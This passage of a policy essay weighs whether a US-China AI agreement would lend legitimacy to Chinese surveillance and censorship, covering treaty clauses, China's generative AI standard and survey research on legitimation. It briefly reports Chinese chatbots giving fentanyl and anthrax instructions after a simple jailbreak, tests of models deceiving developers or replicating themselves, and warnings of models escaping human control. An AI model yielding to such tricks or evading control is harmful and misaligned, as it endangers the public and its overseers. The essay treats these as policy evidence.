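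A lawyer who assures critics that "existing human rights duties continue" is therefore right, but the assurance means less for China, which has not ratified the covenant, than for the United States or Britain, which have.

### The Council of Europe AI convention

Democracies have already negotiated an AI treaty that explicitly exempts some surveillance. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-European democracies took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

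Under Article 3(2) of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Council of the European Union, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. The article adds the understanding that the state will conduct those activities in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention altogether.

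Critics thought the national security exemption was too broad. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called it a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek she doubted that anyone could enforce the obligations because they were "overbroad and fraught with caveats". Governments can also label many activities as national security, including the surveillance of dissidents.

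The Council of Europe (2024) answered part of this in its explanatory report, which helps readers understand the convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. Activities under either exemption remain subject to international law, so the exemptions remove only the duties that the convention itself creates. Security measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, and the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

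The convention also contains language that a silent agreement would lack. In its preamble, the parties oppose the use of AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". Article 21 provides that nothing in the convention limits or otherwise affects human rights guaranteed by other laws and treaties. This is close to a non-endorsement clause, which states that an agreement neither approves a practice nor changes the duties that apply to it. Such clauses have a longer history outside human rights. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed states with rival territorial claims to cooperate by providing that nothing in it prejudiced any party's position on those claims.

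By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

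To critics, an express exemption is worse than silence, because the drafters considered security uses of AI and chose to excuse them. Yet the democracies that objectors want to keep out of a silent agreement with China signed this agreement, with its exemption. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, as EU Monitor notes. These governments could hardly argue that leaving security surveillance out of an AI text means approving of it. Chinese officials could cite the exemption whenever a European government criticised China's security uses of AI.

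### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires governments to have investigative powers, so it goes much further than an agreement that omits surveillance. Russia first proposed the convention, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* describes how it wanted a much wider list of offences, including political ones, than the hacking, fraud and other crimes that negotiators accepted.

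The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) contains the text. Each state must give its authorities the power to:

- order people and companies to preserve stored data, for up to 90 days at a time, and to hand it over;
- search computer systems and copy what they find;
- collect traffic data, which records who communicated with whom and when, in real time;
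- intercept the content of messages in investigations of serious offences, which each state defines for itself.

States must also be able to require service providers to keep the real-time collection secret. Article 23 extends most of these powers beyond cybercrime to electronic evidence of any criminal offence.

Human rights and digital rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that this would give repressive governments an international licence for surveillance. They were particularly concerned about cooperation across borders. The convention requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison could therefore ask another state for a critic's data. TechCentral.ie's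 *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025) reported that American businesses also had concerns, and that dozens of states signed despite these objections.

The convention has several safeguards. Article 6(2) rules out any reading of it "as permitting suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including freedom of expression, religion and peaceful assembly. Article 24 requires states to use the investigative powers proportionately and under safeguards in domestic law. A state may refuse a request for help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty or security. It also need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their ethnic origin, religion or political opinions.

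These grounds for refusal protect a critic whose data is held in a democracy willing to invoke them, but not one whose data is in the country that wants to prosecute. In that case, Article 24 leaves the details to domestic law and provides only for domestic review, so someone facing Chinese police would depend on Chinese courts.

Governments that supported the convention pointed to its rights language and the need for a common text. Costa Rica's delegate called the result "not perfect but possible" and stressed that human rights appeared in both the preamble and the articles, according to Digital Watch. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran forced votes on removing rights safeguards and lost every one, but also that many countries got what they had wanted most, a wide scope for collecting data. The powers are also less new than the criticism suggests. The Budapest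 Convention, an older cybercrime treaty whose 82 parties include the United States, also requires real-time interception. Meduza points out that the new convention does not require anyone to intercept and store a whole population's traffic.

Ninety-six countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention by 4 December 2026, according to Propp's (2026) *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. They include the United Kingdom, Canada and about two-thirds of EU members, but not the United States, where the State Department said in 2025 that it "continues to review the treaty" (Malwarebytes, *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention*). Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The database also lists China among the states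 that signed on the opening day in October 2025.

None of the three ratifying states entered a reservation to the human rights article, though Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse and intimate images. Either these governments sincerely accept the human rights article or, as rights groups would suspect, they expect it not to constrain them.

*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals to expand the convention through an additional treaty, though no one has yet tested the original. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. It also suggests that companies providing advertising, technical support or payments could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia proposes offences of extremism and public disorder, along with wider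 electronic surveillance and online undercover operations. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for proof that any new offence is necessary. In a separate dispute over the rules for meetings of the parties, some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which would make it harder to discuss China's conduct.

This is the best evidence that a technology treaty can serve repression. But the danger comes from powers and offences that governments write into the text, and an agreement that omits surveillance contains neither. They could still be added later. If the agreement set up regular meetings and allowed amendments, Beijing could use those meetings to propose what it now proposes at the UN. Requiring every party to consent to any amendment would let a democracy block such additions.

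### One article in three versions

Small changes in drafting alter what each side could claim. Suppose that the United States and China agreed on this article, invented here for illustration:

> Each Party shall take effective measures to prevent persons in its territory from using AI systems to develop biological weapons.

The silent version ends there. The version with a sovereignty clause adds:

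> Each Party shall choose these measures according to its national conditions and the principle of non-interference in internal affairs.

The version with a non-endorsement clause adds this instead:

> Nothing in this Agreement approves any Party's surveillance of persons or affects any Party's obligations under international human rights law.

| Version | What Beijing could claim | What Washington could claim |
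|---|---|---|
| Silent | Monitoring AI users is one of the "effective measures" it promised to take | The duty concerns biological weapons, so monitoring for any other purpose falls outside the agreement |
| Sovereignty clause | Washington agreed that China alone chooses how to monitor, and criticism is interference | China accepted human rights treaties, so its compliance is not purely an internal affair |
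| Non-endorsement clause | Its monitoring is consistent with the human rights duties it has accepted | China signed a text stating that the agreement does not approve its surveillance |

The version that omits surveillance leaves a gap because "effective measures" is open-ended. Chinese police could log every conversation with a chatbot, search the logs for dissent and describe the programme as biosecurity. That would be a poor reading of the article, since searching for dissent does not prevent biological weapons, but not an absurd one. Negotiators could close most of this gap without mentioning surveillance if they replaced "effective measures" with specific duties to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, secure them against theft, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

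The sovereignty clause adds little legally, because the UN Charter already protects sovereign equality. Politically, it is the worst of the three for critics of repression, because Beijing could quote it whenever Washington raised Xinjiang and say that Washington had agreed to it specifically for AI.

The non-endorsement clause gives critics a sentence to quote back, and Beijing might accept one. China has already signed the cybercrime convention, whose Article 6(2) serves a similar purpose. American negotiators could propose that article's wording and, if Chinese officials objected, ask why, since China signed it in Hanoi. The version above would be harder to obtain because, unlike Article 6(2), it names surveillance. Beijing might also ask for a sovereignty clause in return. The cybercrime convention contains both kinds of clause, in neighbouring articles.

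The clause would deny Beijing a legal argument, but it would not improve anyone's life in China, because it only preserves existing duties and China has not accepted the general treaty duty on privacy. If Beijing refused the clause, the United States could make the same point in a public statement when it signed, or the Senate could attach one as a condition of its consent. A unilateral statement is easier to obtain but carries less weight, because China would not have agreed to it.

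### Readers who are not lawyers

The objectors' best answer is that few people who hear about an agreement will read it as a treaty lawyer would. Most will judge it by the sight of two presidents shaking hands, and state media can leave a non-endorsement clause out of their coverage. The legal rules also matter less if the agreement is a political commitment, because the Vienna Convention governs binding treaties. Everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far has been a political commitment.

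When Estonia signed the cybercrime convention, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI opened its June 2026 report by calling Estonia the 78th state to sign a convention that Russia had initiated. Estonia is among Russia's firmest critics in Europe, and the convention lacks much of what Russia asked for, but a reader of that opening would learn only that Estonia had joined a Russian project. This one report shows how state-aligned media can present a signature, but not whether anyone thought better of Russia as a result.

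But if audiences notice only the ceremony, they would ignore a surveillance clause too, so adding one would not help. The objection would then be to signing anything with Beijing. That objection rests on the premise about the government's standing and is part of the older argument over agreements such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

The premise about silence holds only if some audience notices the omission and does not conclude, as a lawyer would, that it changes nothing. Uyghur campaigners, the journalists who cover them and diplomats who work on human rights do look for such omissions, and some critics complained after the May 2026 summit that the official statements had left the Uyghurs out. A non-endorsement clause, or a plain statement on the day of signature, would answer at least part of their charge. Most Chinese citizens would probably never hear of either, and a foreign ministry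 deciding whether to buy Chinese cameras would have little reason to care.

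## Two meanings of "AI safety" in China

One argument that such an agreement would legitimize repression is that a democracy lends approval to regime security when it signs a text promoting "AI safety", because the same Chinese term can cover both. The usual Chinese phrase for AI safety is 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*). *Anquan* can mean safety, as in preventing accidents, or security, as in stopping deliberate attacks. Officials also use it in phrases such as "political security" and "ideological security", which concern the Communist Party's hold on power. A Chinese official can sign a text about *anquan* without saying which of these meanings it covers.

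Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. He told the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, that when the party talked about *anquan* in AI, it used to mean mostly ideological security, political stability and control of content. In 2024 he saw official documents begin to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety, which is closer to Western worries about catastrophe. The premise is much stronger if the older meaning still applies.

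### The generative AI standard

The best evidence that it is still in force is a national standard for chatbots and similar services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. In their English title, the drafters call its rules "security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" in its translation because it thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems.

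Alex Colville of the China Media Project read the standard differently, arguing in mid-2025 that Western researchers were too quick to believe that China's views on safety were converging with theirs. The standard lists 31 safety risks, headed by breaches of "core socialist values", and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that developers update every month. Colville also found sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly produced by an organisation that played a key role in drafting it. They test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a potential threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity, and academic research or public art as possible forms of extremism.

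The text of the standard supports most of Colville's account. Its 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
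| Rights of other people | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial information |

Many of these would be familiar to a regulator in Brussels. None of them names weapons or loss of control.

The political group gets the most attention. Developers are to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum. The standard also discourages developers from building chatbots that simply avoid politics. Developers prepare 500 questions that a model must refuse and another 500 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept.

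Colville's figures for the question bank come from an appendix marked "for reference", so they are less strictly binding than he implies. The questions about human rights are in the separate sample set. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies are competing so hard. But a company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it, and the standard exists partly to support that registration, so few companies would risk a launch by treating the appendix as optional.

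The standard requires providers to screen what users type, using keywords and other automated means, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. This rule comes closer to surveillance than anything in the question bank. The rule does not tell companies to report anyone to the police, but a company can't count a user's violations without keeping some record of them. The organisations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

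Colville then tested three Chinese models, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, by asking in English for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's own initiatives. Asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened. The test used only a handful of prompts, but the answers are what we would expect if the developers had trained their models for the sample questions.

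The standard omits pathogens and runaway AI systems partly because it applies mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It shows that Chinese regulators count political control as AI safety, but we need other documents to judge whether they also worry about catastrophe.

### Chinese concern about catastrophic risk

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the promises that mostly Western developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets commit companies to look for severe threats by deliberately trying to make their models misbehave, to be open about what the models can do, and to create internal structures responsible for security. The wording is sometimes identical. The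 Chinese version lacks the central idea of the Seoul text, that companies set red lines for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses them.

Colville thought Singer had overstated the pledge's importance. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the generative AI standard, which was already in preparation when they signed, so they probably understood "safety" in the pledge as the party does. That is a fair point about the word, but the pledge's specific promises still count, because a company can test its model for both disloyalty and knowledge of nerve agents.

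Later evidence is harder to explain as borrowed vocabulary. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has tested whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, replicate themselves or deceive their developers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026). MIRI, which collected the Chinese statements in that document, is an American research group that fears AI could cause human extinction.

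The strongest statement appeared on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. In an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The post also cautioned that the essay may express the journal's own view and does not call for slower development. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the warning eleven days later, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

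The *Qiushi* essay does not mention political or ideological security, and it suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. But it also calls for respect for each sovereign state's right to choose a model of governance that suits its national conditions, and it contrasts Western individualism with a balance between individual and public interests that it attributes to developing countries. Anyone who quotes the essay as proof that Beijing shares Western fears should quote these passages too, because they resemble the sovereignty clause that would be worst for critics of repression.

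### How the two meanings fit together

The two meanings appear side by side in official writing. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI in an essay for a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration runs. The first was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and so threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. The second was hacking, for which he named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model. Chen's fear of hacking could support an agreement with Washington, but the first risk he lists is about regime security. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, pointed out that the essay does not mention human extinction.

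That same week a commentary in *Guangming Daily*, a party newspaper, warned of extreme loss-of-control risks from AI agents. It welcomed the third version of the safety framework and, in the same sentence, praised official collections of Chinese-language data for helping to correct the values of large models. The writer apparently saw the framework and the data collections as parts of one policy.

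Chinese officials have thus added concern about catastrophe to the older meaning of "AI safety" without replacing it. Sheehan and Colville disagree less than their articles suggest, since Sheehan describes this addition and Colville describes the older meaning, which still comes first. Wang is right that Beijing counts ideological control as part of AI safety, and some Chinese officials also share Western researchers' fears.

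Companies have limited time for testing, though, so the two kinds of safety may compete for it. In late 2025 Colville reported in another article for the China Media Project that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots had given accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax after a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Getting the instructions took about five minutes, while some models that British government testers examined took up to seven hours to break, though the testers and methods were different. If registration depends mostly on answers to political questions, a developer has good commercial reasons to focus its testing on those questions. A company that already updates a question bank every month could address this by adding questions about pathogens, without needing a new system.

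Colville also quoted an official commentary that said the safety framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. A government can want that and still fear losing control of AI. But it means Beijing has reasons to promote "safety" other than reducing AI's dangers, and a foreign signature on a safety agreement would serve them.

### Safety work that could serve censorship

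A practical form of the premise is that American or European researchers might help build tools of repression while working with Chinese colleagues on safety. Some safety methods can be used this way. A content filter usually relies on a classifier, a model that learns from examples people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The same software can learn to block requests for help with a pathogen or criticism of the party, depending on which examples are labelled unacceptable.

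Much the same is true of the methods that steer a model's answers. Developers ask the model difficult questions, have people mark the good answers, train the model towards those answers and test it again. American companies use this process to stop models from explaining how to make weapons. The Chinese standard recommends question banks, further training and retesting for all 31 of its risks, including threats to national unity.

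Other kinds of shared work have few uses in repression, or have them only if negotiators draft carelessly:

| Shared work | Possible use in censorship or monitoring | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | New examples turn a pathogen filter into a political one | Compare results without sharing filters or labelled data |
| Steering of model output | The same training teaches a model to avoid political subjects | Leave the methods to each country's developers |
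| Screening of users | Records kept to find attackers also identify dissidents | Leave it out of the agreement |
| Oversight of computing centres | Little if inspectors measure computing power, more if they check data or customers | Inspect hardware and the amount of computing only |
| Tests for pathogen knowledge | Very little, since the questions are about biology | Keep the tests to named dangers |
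| Incident hotline | Little, unless an "incident" can be a piece of political content | Define incidents by physical harm or damage to computer systems |

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 doesn't define "AI incident", so the hotline needs a definition. Given Chen's list, a Chinese official might sincerely regard a deepfake of Xi as an AI incident and ask the American side who made it.

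Inspecting computing centres could help censors, depending on what the inspectors check. An inspector can estimate how much computing power a training run used without reading any of the data. But researchers are also working on ways to verify which data a model learned from. The Chinese standard bars developers from using a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or unhealthy, and a reliable check on training data would make that rule much easier to enforce.

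*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most systematic study of what rivals could safely work on together. It examines verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and model evaluation. For each, it considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that cooperation would be easier on verification and protocols than in the other two areas.

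Censorship and domestic repression are not among the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues list. They do not claim the list is complete, and they come near the subject twice, when they warn that a partner could use shared computing resources for harmful purposes and that governments sometimes shape technical standards to suit their own interests. But they are mainly concerned with harm to the other country, such as a hidden flaw in a jointly built system. They do not assess the effects on people living under the partner government.

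This omission affects their advice. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly test models for "false or biased content", since such tests reveal fewer secrets than tests of hacking ability. That makes sense for American national security, but "false and harmful information" is one of the eight risks under core socialist values. A joint test of false content would need an agreed list of falsehoods, and the Chinese side would already have one. Tests of biological knowledge, by contrast, may expose military secrets but are of almost no use to a censor. Negotiators who consider only national security could therefore choose the work that is worst for human rights.

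China would probably gain very little from cooperation on Chinese-language filters, because Chinese companies already sell one another censorship tools and Western researchers publish many of their methods. Cooperation on minority languages is a more serious concern. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation could be especially useful for evaluating models in many languages, and they are right, but a shared project to make safety filters work in Uyghur would help fill the gap in monitoring that Ryan and colleagues described.

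An older case shows that sharing a safety device need not strengthen repression. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as an example of a country with a technological lead sharing technology in its own interest. The locks did not help the KGB find dissidents, and a method for testing an AI model for pathogen knowledge would be about as little help to Chinese security services.

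### Naming the dangers instead

Supporters of an agreement can answer the premise about terminology simply by leaving out the word "safety." The text can instead commit its parties to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons, prevent attacks on power grids and hospitals, and keep AI systems from evading human control. The two governments already wrote their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons this way.

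Other words raise the same difficulty, so removing one is not enough. Xi has spoken of guarding against "misuse or malicious use", which could include a deepfake that mocks him. At the Shanghai conference he called for "technological monitoring", by which he may have meant monitoring AI systems, the people who use them, or both. The Chinese standard on core socialist values is officially a cybersecurity standard, although "cybersecurity" sounds purely technical in English. Drafters who mean breaking into or disabling computer systems should therefore use those words.

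They would also have to check the Chinese version. Such agreements normally have equally authoritative English and Chinese texts, and a translator could easily reintroduce *anquan* by translating "AI risks" as "AI *anquan* risks", a routine expression in Chinese policy writing. A short list of definitions in both languages would prevent most of this. Chinese newspapers could still call the result an AI safety agreement, and many readers would see only the headline. But neither text would contain anything an official could quote to defend a political filter.

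## Whether an agreement raises a repressive government's standing

Even a carefully worded agreement might help the Chinese government simply because foreign leaders had signed it. On this view, Beijing would gain a reputation as a responsible power and use it to dismiss its critics. Political scientists have tested parts of this causal claim, though apparently never with an AI agreement.

Legitimation requires some audience to see the government or its practices as rightful, so a better reputation alone is not enough. A Dutch diplomat could trust Beijing to keep its word on pathogens and still think that Chinese police should not track Uyghurs. The premise therefore needs two steps: the agreement improves the government's reputation, and the better reputation then makes repression easier to defend or carry out. Most of the research concerns the first step.

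The answer may also differ by audience.

| Audience | What the agreement would have to change | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese public | People who hear of it become happier with the government or less troubled by surveillance | A survey that tells a random half of respondents about the agreement |
| Uyghurs and other targets | They give up on foreign help, or the police treat them more harshly | Interviews with exiles, and records of arrests and sentences |
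| Other governments | They stop criticising Beijing or copy its methods because of the agreement | Shifts in statements and purchases that trade and aid do not explain |
| International bodies | China wins votes or posts that it would otherwise have lost | Voting records before and after |

### Foreign praise and the Chinese public

ChinaFile's book excerpt *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* explains why a government without elections would want approval from abroad. Beijing cannot easily prove that it is popular, so it seeks foreign acceptance. Its implicit message to citizens is "you may not have elected us, but everyone else accepts us".

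Chinese newspapers put this idea into practice. In *Praise from the International Community*, Fang (2022) collected 2,076 favourable quotations from 723 foreign experts in 31 Chinese-language news outlets, covering four separate years between 2010 and 2016. About 41 per cent of the experts were American, although the same outlets often attacked the United States. The economist Joseph Stiglitz appeared 97 times. Some articles distorted what the expert had written. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that a modern state needs capacity, the rule of law and democratic accountability, and Global Times presented this as an argument for "strong government".

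An American president's signature would be more useful to Chinese editors than a professor's remark, so we should expect them to use it. But Fang measured what the outlets printed and did not test whether readers believed it. Fang also found only about 17 quotations per outlet per year, though the search probably missed some.

Tan, Steinberg and McDowell (2021), in *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*, report three online experiments in China, each with more than 2,700 respondents. The experiments covered the Belt and Road Initiative, the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and China's gifts of COVID-19 vaccines. One group read about the project's success, another read about its failures, and a control group read neither. Respondents who read about the bank's success were told that it had "attracted global praise". All respondents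 then rated their satisfaction with the central government from 0 to 10.

| Project | Control group's average | Effect of reading about success | Effect of reading about failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road | 8.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Infrastructure bank | 7.69 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Vaccine aid | 8.50 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

None of the effects of success is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error largely rule out a gain above 0.2 points. Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe a political dividend from success, which their results do not support. They offer two plausible explanations for the weak result: satisfaction was already so high that it could hardly rise, and respondents had already seen much good news about these projects. Both would apply to an AI agreement that state media had praised for weeks. The effects of failure suggest that Beijing would also take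 a small risk by signing, since citizens might think less of the government if the agreement collapsed.

The respondents were younger and better educated than the average citizen. The projects were also Chinese-led, and recognition from a rival might impress people more. There is also contrary evidence. In a survey experiment with 2,236 people in China, Ric Neo and a co-author found that positively slanted misinformation about the economy and air pollution did increase support for the government. However, people experience the economy and air pollution every day, whereas few have any experience of AI-made pathogens or of the agreements that might prevent them.

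### Foreign criticism and the Chinese public

If democracies refused an agreement that omits surveillance, they might criticise China more loudly instead, so the effects of criticism matter too. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011. It did so mostly when the pressure came from the United States, especially at times of tension.

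Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016 to find out why the party would publicise criticism of itself. One group read a short statement in which an American spokeswoman criticised women's rights in China, another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. American criticism made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree that women's rights were inadequate and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. African Union criticism had no measurable effect. The backlash was strongest among people with the most national pride.

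At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told the people who had read criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. When they answered the question again, the backlash to the American statement had disappeared. That result is a little less secure than the others because the same people had already answered the question once.

A real event produced a similar pattern. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* examines survey answers from around the time President Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011. After the meeting, Chinese respondents became more likely to call China democratic. Among respondents who were more patriotic than average, the increase was more than 11 percentage points over the following five days.

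These findings suggest that criticism from Washington in an AI agreement might not make Chinese citizens think worse of their government. An American demand for a surveillance clause might even help the party, because state media could present it as an attack on China. But women's rights are a much safer subject than Xinjiang, and Gruffydd-Jones chose them partly because researchers cannot responsibly ask people in China about more sensitive abuses. Neither study tested the effects of praise or silence. In later work, Gruffydd-Jones notes that in some experiments elsewhere, people who learned of foreign criticism became more critical of their own governments.

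### What autocracies seek from recognition

Comparative research confirms that many autocracies want recognition. In a 2017 article based on a survey of experts on 98 countries, Christian von Soest and Julia Grauvogel listed international engagement as one of six ways authoritarian governments claim a right to rule. The others are ideology, a founding story, the leader's personal qualities, correct procedures and good performance. Like Fang, they studied governments' claims, which are easier to observe than whether anyone accepts them.

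Alexander Dukalskis's 2021 book *Making the World Safe for Dictatorship* describes how autocracies manage their image abroad. They promote a good image, for example through friendly media and invited visitors, and obstruct a bad one by denying visas or threatening exiles. An AI agreement would help a government promote itself but would not help it silence exiles, and silencing exiles is the part of image management that most resembles the repression critics fear.

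James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued in 2011 that governments that torture join the UN Convention against Torture to signal their resolve. A ruler who joins runs a greater risk of prosecution after losing power, so joining signals to opponents that the ruler intends to do whatever it takes to keep it. They found that autocrats who joined stayed in office longer and faced less opposition, but did not torture less. An agreement on pathogens would not expose anyone in Beijing to prosecution for repression, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it. The finding is more of a problem for critics who want human rights language in an AI agreement, because it suggests that a repressive government can agree to such language and benefit from it.

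### How Chinese media presented the 2026 talks

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the first news of the September understanding, reported the dialogue and the incident channel in a few sentences without praising anyone. Two days later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether bilateral talks meant Beijing was moving towards the American approach. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always taken part in AI governance with a "constructive and responsible attitude" and had contributed "Chinese solutions", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He also repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel. On 1 October, a commentary from China Economic Net described the dialogue as an example set by major powers for the rest of the world.

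Chinese scholars saw the talks as recognition of China's status even when American officials tried to withhold that recognition. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American acknowledgement that China was a competitor on an "equal footing". Bessent had said that the United States could hold the talks because it was ahead, and that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Even if American negotiators describe an agreement modestly, they evidently cannot control how Chinese readers hear about it.

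The use of foreign voices that Fang documented also continued. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported an October meeting between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and two prominent Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. In Xinhua's account, the Americans congratulated Xi on his successful visit to the United States and said they hoped the two countries would cooperate more on AI. The article was in English, so it was probably meant for readers abroad.

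The objection would be much stronger if Chinese officials cited the talks to defend their AI rules, which require companies to test chatbots for political obedience. The coverage contains no clear example of this. The closest is People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), which contrasts the agreement to hold talks with what it calls American attempts to "smear" China's AI industry, but this contrast defends Chinese companies more than Chinese censorship.

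Articles that praise the domestic rules have mostly left out the talks with Washington. Yang and Wu (2026), in *中国的AI治理方案，可贵在何处？*, a commentary on a state-run news site, praise the registration of generative AI services as part of a balance between development and security but do not mention the talks. The China Economic Net commentary praises the talks without citing the domestic rules.

The two kinds of article could easily merge. China Economic Net puts the spread of false information first in its list of AI risks, ahead of privacy leaks and discrimination, and Chinese censors also use "false information" as a category. A signed agreement would give editors stronger material than a promise to talk. The record so far covers only a few months of meetings, so it is weak evidence about what would follow a real commitment.

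### Uyghurs and other governments

An agreement may harm the people under surveillance even if it persuades no one that surveillance is right. IANS, relaying a report in *The Diplomat*, described several Uyghurs who had lost confidence in lobbying Washington after the May summit and were looking for other ways to help detained relatives. Activists who lose hope may stop collecting testimony or speaking in public. These Uyghurs were reacting to the summit, however. Salih Hudayar, an activist in Virginia, said that Trump's decision to meet Xi "is itself the biggest loss for us". He wanted China to end the abuses before any talks, so a surveillance clause in an AI agreement would not have satisfied him.

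The Chinese government sometimes treats prisoners better when it wants prestige. In September 1993, nine days before the vote on who would host the 2000 Olympics, it released the dissident Wei Jingsheng from prison six months early, as Gruffydd-Jones recounts in a study of political prisoners. Beijing lost the vote, the police detained Wei again in 1994, and a court later sentenced him to 14 years. The episode shows that the leadership cared enough about its standing to make a small, temporary concession, but it doesn't show that an honour already granted would have made his treatment worse.

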